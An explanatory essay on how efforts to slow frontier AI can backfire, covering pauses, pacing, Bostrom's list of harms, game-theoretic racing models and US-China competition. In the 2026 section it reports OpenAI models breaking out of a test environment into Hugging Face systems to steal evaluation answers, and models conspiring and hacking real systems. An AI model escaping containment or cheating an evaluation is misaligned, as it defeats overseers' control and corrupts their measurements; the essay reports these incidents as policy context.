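# How Efforts to Slow AI for Safety Can Backfire, and How to Weigh the Risk

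## What slowing AI means and how it can backfire

In the AI safety debate, a slowdown is any deliberate measure that makes AI capabilities advance or spread later than they otherwise would. People who propose slowdowns mostly fear that companies will build systems nobody can control before anyone knows how to make them safe. They want extra time for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), better security and laws that take years to write. Many of their critics share this fear but doubt that slowing down helps, because the attempt can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. For instance, a less careful rival may take the lead, or the public may stop believing the people who gave the warning.

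The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, which in 2026 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies train and run their models on compute, meaning chips and time on them. A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of its closest rival, and leads at the frontier are short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead over China at about six to seven months. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thought it unclear which company was ahead and put any lead at a few months. One reason leads are short is fast-following, in which a trailing developer uses the leader's outputs, published methods and cheaper later inputs to advance at lower cost. The best-documented form is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs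 of another.

Any claim about the effects of a slowdown also needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, describes a proposal that companies stop training stronger models for six months. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have stopped nothing. Claims that a pause did harm need a baseline too. If a rival was already building data centres as fast as it could buy chips, a pause elsewhere can't have made it build faster.

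### The measures people propose

A pause is a slowdown in which training of more capable models stops for a time. Pacing is milder: development continues at a deliberately reduced rate, for example under a limit on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research. Pacing only works if someone can measure the rate. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its models improved over time and proposed perplexity as a pacing measure. (Perplexity captures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.)

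In a release delay, a company holds a finished model back from the public while development continues. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. A delay still slows the spread of those capabilities, including to rivals who would have learned from the released model. Governments can also force companies to delay or suspend models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

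Chip restrictions slow AI by limiting compute. A government that bans the export of advanced chips slows the countries that can't get them elsewhere, and participants in the 2023 debate expected governments to use such bans against countries that refused to join a pause. Laws can also restrict developers directly. David Manheim, one of those participants, suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models easily and examine frontier models for signs of danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than these, proposing that states halt work on AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. Other laws slow AI by accident, and Bostrom mentions taxes on data centres and employment rules that make it harder to lay off workers. Anyone judging these laws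 would still want to know whether slower AI is good or bad.

Public campaigns, such as open letters, protests and warnings from researchers, aim to bring about one of these measures or change what companies and legislators consider acceptable.

Other people try to redirect the field. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) defines slowing broadly, to include shifting money and researchers from risky projects to safer ones, and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Safety research fits this definition, as does founding or joining a frontier company in the hope of making it more careful, though that also adds talent to the race. Grace's own list includes ordinary options, such as publishing less research that helps competitors, or agreeing in advance on the conditions under which companies would stop. She thinks people dismiss slowing AI partly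 because the phrase makes them picture sabotage or world government. She replies that societies already hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethics, including human cloning and nuclear energy.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

In December 2022, Grace found that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly ignored the option of slowing it down. That changed three months later with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open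 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a stop to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. Even so, people could not agree on what they were arguing about. The organisers of the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter. Manheim thought afterwards that many opponents were attacking something the pause's supporters had never suggested.

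By the summer of 2026, calls to prepare for a possible slowdown were coming from inside the AI companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to an evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this choice, and the use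 of "pacing" instead of "pause", allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

In September the executives went further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on why the industry should slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* recounts. President Trump refused, on the ground that China would catch up, and Beijing called the appeals fearmongering. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). (Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities.)

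The signatories of 2026 considered the risk of backfire, which those of 2023 mostly did not. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked for shared tools first. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

### How a pause, or the push for one, can do harm

Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has compiled the fullest list of what could go wrong. Most of his 2026 paper is a model of the best time to launch a superintelligent system. But he points out that nobody directly controls that time, and he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or efforts to bring one about, could have bad effects besides delaying the benefits of AI. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. This is a reason to investigate each of them, but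 not yet to reject a particular slowdown.

Three of the fourteen concern rivals:

- Work continues elsewhere, either underground or among less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states.
- The campaign for a pause draws attention to the strategic importance of AI, and competition between states intensifies.
- States agree on a pause, but each has a reason to cheat while the others comply. Some run covert programmes, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.

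Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to labs in countries without one. She also expected those countries' governments to encourage investment to leap ahead while they had the chance.

A pause can backfire by making later progress faster. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, which builds up an overhang of unused capacity. When the pause ends, companies put all of it to use at once. Bostrom thinks such a jump is riskier than steady progress, partly because society will have had less practice living with weaker systems. In the extreme version, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and by then no government can control them.

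Four items have to do with trust and political reaction:

- The pause comes too early. People conclude that it was pointless and are less willing to pause when it would help.
- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose their credibility.
- Supporters of AI push back. Leading companies and AI authorities close ranks to play down the risk, and safety researchers lose funding and influence.
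- Some campaigners become extreme or violent, and attitudes polarise until institutions can't pass carefully adjusted rules.

Together, the first two are a problem for anyone who expects the danger to arrive late, because a campaign can damage later efforts either by winning too early or by losing.

The remaining six are lasting side effects, and they are a mixed bag:

- Badly designed regulation adds paperwork and slows useful products without reducing the serious risks.
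- An exemption for national security moves AI work from civilian companies to the military, with less oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.
- The pause causes a recession, and people come to see the world as a fight over a fixed stock of resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce, whether they come from today's AI or from elsewhere.
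- Enforcement requires a strong apparatus of control, which pushes society in a totalitarian direction.
- A temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

Some of the fourteen work against each other, so adding them all up would be a mistake. Bostrom notes that tight global enforcement leaves less room for secret programmes but raises the risk of a permanent ban, while loose enforcement does the reverse. Some people also find certain items far-fetched. Astral Codex Ten dismisses the worry about world dictatorship, arguing that global treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they don't work.

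Nine of the harms on Bostrom's list, as he words them, require an actual pause. The other five can follow from the campaign alone: bad regulation, loss of credibility for people who warn about AI, sharper competition between states, industry pushback and extremism. An organisation that thinks its campaign has a one in twenty chance of producing a pause therefore can't discount those five by a factor of twenty. It should also count the side benefits that Bostrom mentions, since a failed campaign may still bring more money for safety research from people who find such research more acceptable than a pause.

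Bostrom's list is about pauses and the push for them, so it leaves out capability spillover, a risk of attempts to redirect the field. Spillover is an increase in general AI capability caused by work meant to improve safety. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce harm, but it also makes the model more useful, which gives the company more revenue to spend on training its successor. Spillover can also occur during a pause, if researchers who can't train larger models spend the time on safety methods that also make the next model stronger. Belrose feared the opposite problem, that governments enforcing a pause would require approval for safety research in order to check it for such effects, which would slow safety work substantially.

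### Specifying a proposal before judging it

To avoid the confusion of 2023, it helps to specify who slows down, what stops, when and for how long, what ends the slowdown, and what would happen without it before estimating any harm. These details affect which harms could occur.

Bostrom compares slowdowns by who imposes them: a company that uses up its own lead to take extra precautions, one government that imposes a moratorium, or states that agree on a prohibition. He finds the company's own pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement apparatus and is unlikely to become permanent. It ends when a competitor catches up, which also means it can't last long when leads are short.

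The timing and length of a pause also matter. Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, in which whoever is ahead waits until dangerous AI is close, when researchers have better models to study, and then stops for slightly less time than their lead over the closest rival. If that rival is two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. But nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.

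A slowdown can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a demanding condition by calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A date is easier to check, but it may arrive before the safety problem is solved. With a condition, people may never agree that it has been met, and Bostrom doubts that regulators could write sensible safety criteria precisely enough.

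The table describes the 2023 letter and Anthropic's delay in these terms, alongside an invented case simple enough to calculate with.

| | 2023 letter | Anthropic's delay | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows | All AI labs | Anthropic | The leading company, alone |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Pre-training of the next flagship model | All training of models stronger than its current best |
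| What continues | Other AI research and existing products | Smaller-scale internal research | Sales, small experiments, safety research, chip purchases |
| When | Immediately | November 2026 | Immediately, without an incident as the trigger |
| How long | At least six months | At least six weeks | Six months |
| What ends it | No stated condition | Satisfactory progress on security by January, or else an extension | The date alone |
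| What happens otherwise | In dispute: perhaps no such training within six months | Pre-training starts in November | The company trains and releases one stronger model within the six months |

In this invented case, the company is three months ahead of its closest American rival and six months ahead of its closest Chinese one, consistent with the short leads that Bostrom and ChinaTalk describe. It announces the pause publicly, asks nothing of its rivals and moves the freed researchers to safety and security work. No law requires any of this. Without the pause, those researchers would have kept improving capabilities, and all the rivals would have continued at their present speed.

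The leader would lose its lead even if its rivals simply kept their present speed. The American rival would draw level after three months and be three months ahead by the end, when the Chinese rival would have just caught up. But rivals might speed up to exploit the opening, or slow down because the leader no longer gives them a stronger model to copy.

The first step is to estimate each harm separately, starting with the reactions of rival companies and countries, then catch-up after the pause, spillover, loss of trust and political backlash. The second is to weigh those harms against the benefits of six months of extra safety work. If the harms outweigh the benefits, a different form of slowdown may still do better, since changing who slows down or what ends the pause can eliminate some harms. Whoever goes ahead should decide beforehand which results would count as failure, and then watch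 for them.

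## Estimating how rival companies will respond

A company that pauses alone may give up its lead without slowing anyone else, because its rivals keep training. How much the field slows depends on the length of the lead and on whether rivals change their own speed. In the hypothetical example from the last section (a three-month lead and a six-month pause), a rival that keeps its current speed catches up after three months and then advances the frontier itself, so the frontier ends up three months behind the baseline. During the second half of the pause, the company falls behind its rival without delaying the frontier any further.

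Here is the same sum for rivals that react, with leads in months of work at the present pace:

| Rival's speed during the pause | Rival draws level after | Rival's lead after six months | Frontier behind baseline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its present speed | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Unchanged | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 20% faster | 2.5 months | 4.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% faster | 2 months | 6 months | 0 months |

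The rival would have to work more than 50% faster for the pause to speed up progress at the frontier. That would be hard for a company that already buys as many chips as it can. A pause by one company is therefore more likely to delay progress by less than the length of the pause than to speed it up.

A company that loses its lead by pausing also loses influence. The new leader may be less careful, and the company that paused has fewer customers, less revenue for its next training run and less say when governments ask leading developers which precautions are practical. A surgical pause avoids much of this. After two months, the company in the example would still be one month ahead, and the frontier would have been delayed by the full two months. All of this depends on the rival's speed, which is hard to estimate.

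### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why rivals push each other into danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

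Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing safety below *s* − 0.2, so winning is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.4. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the rival would do better by cutting its own and overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

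Now let the leader slow down alone, by publicly fixing a higher safety level and sticking to it. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse this move, but their payoffs are enough to work it out:

- At 0.5, the rival wins with safety just under 0.3. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%.
- At 0.6, the rival wins with just under 0.4, and the risk is back where it started.
- At 0.7, the rival wins with just under 0.5, and the risk falls to about 50%.

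In all three cases the leader loses the race. A little restraint makes the world less safe, but a lot makes it safer, because the rival only has to undercut the leader by 0.2 and doesn't want to take more risk than that. This result depends heavily on the last assumption, since a rival that considers the danger imaginary would not stop at 0.5.

A pause can also shrink the lead without improving safety, for instance if the company spends the time on legal disputes. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Keeping the lead at 0.2 but raising enmity to 1 has the same effect, whereas lowering enmity to 0.2 lets the leader take complete precautions. More competitors also raise the risk here. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, the average risk is 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and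 83% for five.

These percentages come from a model with one finish line, in which each team chooses once and can't respond to what a rival does next. They are therefore not forecasts, and a model like this can't be used to predict whether rivals would follow a company that slows.

### When rivals have a reason to follow

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop developing for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the danger lasts as long as either firm continues. When the risk is low relative to the profits from further development,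 each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops, but neither wants to go first.

If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they avoid disaster, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and prefer to stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, since whoever stops first gives up profit while the danger continues. Every equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own) also ends in disaster when each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop.

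Real companies can resume after a pause, and a second model covers that case. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms vary their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that line, the risk grows with the distance. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on how the danger of racing, summarised as a single disaster rate, compares with two cutoffs:

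- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both at a safe pace for good.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can sustain itself and unconditional racing can't.

The first cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing, so the harm they do each other partly cancels the gain. The second applies to a firm deciding whether to race against a rival that always races, so the full gain from the firm's own progress counts.

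In the worked example, the disaster rate of 0.9 falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible. A firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing and the first firm has to resume, the first firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing all along. Slowing is therefore irrational against a rival committed to racing, but a company that thinks its rival might reciprocate risks little by trying it.

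In both versions, the trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up. An observer who sees rivals keep racing in the first weeks of a leader's pause therefore learns little about whether they will eventually pause too. Their behavior after they catch up is more informative. A leader who hopes its rivals will reciprocate has to be willing to lose its lead first, which few boards would want.

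*Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both treat a large shared danger as a reason for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, arguing that the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so its size cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying. The disagreement depends on whether waiting lowers the chance of disaster. Waiting achieves nothing if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, and in that case the danger cancels out. But if the leader's own models are the main source of danger, its pause provides a period of safety even before anyone responds. This favours pausing while clearly ahead over pausing when tied.

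Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large a safety benefit would persuade one of three racing companies to slow down alone. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly disaster rates added up) by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of what all the companies have at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% per month of delay. If one rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because delaying together leaves everyone's odds of winning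 unchanged.

When one of Gan's companies cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two slow down from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6%, so the lone company achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. This is weaker evidence that rivals follow than it appears, because most of the reduction comes from an assumption that each company carries its own third of the hazard, so a company that nearly stops removes most of its third. By Gan's formulas, the rivals' slowdown delays their arrival at the end of the dangerous period only from 18 months to about 20. Had they stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm, so a company that stops while its rivals are level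 with it removes none of the risk.

The direction of the rivals' response can change too. When one of *N* equally matched companies holds back slightly, Gan finds that the others slow down if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company keeps by merely surviving, and otherwise speed up. The multiple is 3 for three companies, 8 for four and 15 for five. A company that holds back raises the others' chances of winning. If the prize is huge, they slow down because they now have more to lose from a catastrophe. If it is modest, they speed up because the stronger effect is that an extra month's head start shifts their odds by more than before. Rivals are therefore less likely to reciprocate when there are more of them. All these figures are illustrative. Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing companies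 would spend exactly half their compute on research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a similar race, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because others will impose the danger on them anyway and they may as well try to win. But according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economists also find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Rivals have little reason to change their training schedules in response to a press release that the company can reverse next month.

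Evidence on how people behave in such a race is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which safe development moved a player forward one step a round and unsafe development one and a half. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. If a company pauses, rivals who see its restraint may show restraint too, and those who have caught up feel less pressure. But once the company that paused has fallen behind, it is tempted to cut corners itself. Participants in a short game have no investors or payroll, so this experiment deserves less weight than a single well-documented case from the industry.

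The models also differ on transparency. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the random example above, two such teams would face a 50% risk, against 67% if everything were public, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind can see how much caution it must give up to stay ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, secrecy protects firms that cheat. If capabilities stay hidden for six months and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. The second result matters more for a company that wants others to follow its pause, because rivals respond to what they can verify. Outside evaluators who work inside the company and report on unreleased models would help rivals verify the pause.

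### Anthropic's delay in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In a March 2023 essay on its views on AI safety, the company wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it generally tried not to speed up progress in capabilities. This was a release delay, in the last section's terms. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and gained a mass audience. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023.

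Google had also been holding back a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021. So at least two companies with working systems were waiting, and a third company's release led both to stop waiting. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A norm of holding back lasts only until one company with a system to release decides to release it.

Anthropic's delay may still have slowed AI development. If the company had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the same scramble might have started several months earlier. But this assumes that a release by a small, little-known company would have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did, which is far from obvious. OpenAI might also have released ChatGPT when it did, whatever Anthropic did.

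The loss of influence is easier to judge. Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot but was one of the leading companies by 2026, so it evidently recovered from its late start with consumers. However, Anthropic kept training models during the delay, so its recovery is little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped training.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI did stop training, and its rivals knew about it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI stopped training again from 20 September to 1 October and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

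These pauses don't test the theory cleanly, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) stressed that the company had allowed its models to conspire with one another and hack real systems. A developer that has to repair its containment would lose some weeks whether or not it hoped to set an example. Competitors who believed their own containment was sound had less reason to pause, but the breach also gave them new evidence about how their own models might behave. A person familiar with the matter said that it had started a broader shift in thinking across the labs about scaling safely, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If rivals slowed after that, fear of a similar accident would explain it at least as well as OpenAI's restraint.

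Leaders of the other companies had spoken in favour of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh count both Musk, who runs xAI, and Hassabis among those who supported Amodei's September essay. These statements did not oblige Google, xAI or Meta to train less. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, the executives were saying that they would prefer everyone to stop, and each of them would say the same in a race that no company leaves.

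Anthropic went further by delaying pre-training, but the delay came two months after OpenAI had resumed, and its end depended on Anthropic's own security. It therefore looks more like a separate reaction to similar dangers than a reply to OpenAI. The two slowdowns didn't overlap, so each company paused while the other was free to train.

Product launches are poor evidence of how rivals responded on this timescale. A model that a rival released in August or September 2026 had mostly been trained before OpenAI stopped. Better evidence of whether Google, Meta or xAI reacted would be when their next large training runs began, whether they moved compute or staff to safety work, and whether they changed existing plans. Unless companies publish this information, outsiders can easily mistake a launch on schedule for a decision to exploit a competitor's pause.

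The cause of OpenAI's position in December is just as hard to identify. The September pause lasted eleven days, so if every rival kept its speed, OpenAI lost about that much time relative to them. That matters when leads are a few months, but it would not by itself put a leader well behind its rivals. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back more, because customers who wanted a better model had to wait or go elsewhere.

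GPT-6.2 was poorly received, and any customers who left after trying it more likely left because of the product than because of the pauses. A pause delays a model but does not make customers dislike it. The slowdown would still be partly responsible if GPT-6.2 disappointed because OpenAI rushed it out to replace the shelved model, or restricted it heavily for safety reasons. To separate losses caused by the delay from losses caused by the product, one could compare customer numbers between the pauses and the launch with those after the launch.

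Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in August that it would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" for humans to stay in charge of their civilisation. The sequence of events fits his view. OpenAI's pauses may well have improved its own security, which was their immediate purpose, but there is much less evidence that they slowed the other companies.

### How worry about AI created more competitors

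Some of these rivals exist because their founders were worried about AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI laboratory, the year before. In the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, he proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit.

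The pattern repeated twice. In 2021, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as a company devoted to AI safety. In March 2023, Musk registered xAI and, later that month, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. When he introduced the company in July, he said that he would have liked to pause advanced AI but did not think a pause was realistic.

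Each founder assumed the race would happen anyway, then added a competitor to it. The racing models suggest that this makes the race more dangerous if the newcomer behaves like everyone else. In Gan's main calibration, two companies spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. With three companies, these figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four, to 95% and 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed.

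The founders would reply that their companies behave differently from others. Anthropic has argued since its early days that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier can show customers and governments what good practice looks like. Amodei calls the result he hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt each other's precautions to avoid looking careless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer some theoretical support, finding that a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed can make private competitors more cautious. But such a project can accept coming second, while a private company has to keep raising money from investors who care whether its models are competitive.

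The best practical evidence for a race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. This is what we would expect if the founders' argument were right. However, the British government had also asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure. Copying a policy also doesn't commit a company to its most expensive provisions. Anthropic itself later dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

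Judging how much harm or good these companies did requires knowing what their founders and investors would have done otherwise. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to release its chatbots. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so another company might equally have built a popular chatbot a year or two after OpenAI did. If Anthropic's founders hadn't started it, they might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more cautious, or just made it faster. Their departure gave the industry another competitor, but it also took talent away from the leading company.

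Nobody can observe these alternatives, and the people who know the most about them have a stake in the answer. The case against founding OpenAI seems stronger to me than the case against founding Anthropic, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT visibly hurried Google, while Anthropic entered a race that was already under way.

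## Estimating how rival countries will respond

The American government could stop Google from exploiting a pause by OpenAI, but it can't stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from doing so. This is why China comes up in almost every argument about slowing AI in the United States. In April 2023, a month after the open letter, three technology experts told a Senate subcommittee why they opposed a pause. Fox News reported that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable agreement with other countries was close to impossible. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir warned against giving up the American advantage to China, which requires AI models to display "socialist characteristics".

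The strongest version of the argument against slowing down is that the American lead is a matter of months, and China has no reason to stop while it has a chance of overtaking, nor can anyone force it to. AI is also beginning to speed up AI research, so whoever is ahead when that acceleration becomes rapid may stay ahead permanently. The leader could then have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough technological superiority to dominate the world. If an authoritarian government gets there first, the loss of freedom might be permanent, and no amount of American safety research would prevent it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes this remark and disputes it.

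Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing then gives the better outcome whatever the other country does. They reject the view, partly because a race also endangers the winner, who may lose control of its AI or face a preventive war by a rival that fears domination. If those dangers make a race between both countries worse than letting the rival race alone, a country that expects its rival to race does better to hold back. They concede that a country may be right to race against an opponent certain to race, but find such certainty implausible.

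Much of this disagreement is about values and the size of the danger. But whether an American slowdown would let China take the lead is also a quantitative question. The answer depends on how far ahead the United States is and how fast China would advance if American companies stopped producing better models for it to learn from.

### How far behind China is

The figure of about seven months comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models reached a given score seven months after American ones on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Individual comparisons are much less certain than the average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. That suggests a gap of more than five months. However, Epoch's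 margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the score of GPT-5, released only a month earlier.

Most other estimates from 2026 are shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. A manager at Alibaba Cloud spoke of a 100-day gap, according to *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026). Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by just 2.7% in March. But models with similar scores can still be several months apart, especially on tests where all the best models do well.

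A bigger problem for the seven-month figure is that, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so China may have narrowed the gap since 2025. But Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

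The gap also looks smallest right after a Chinese release. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented it as proof that China could close the gap quickly. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also building their next models by then, so an average over several releases is a better guide to the gap than any one launch.

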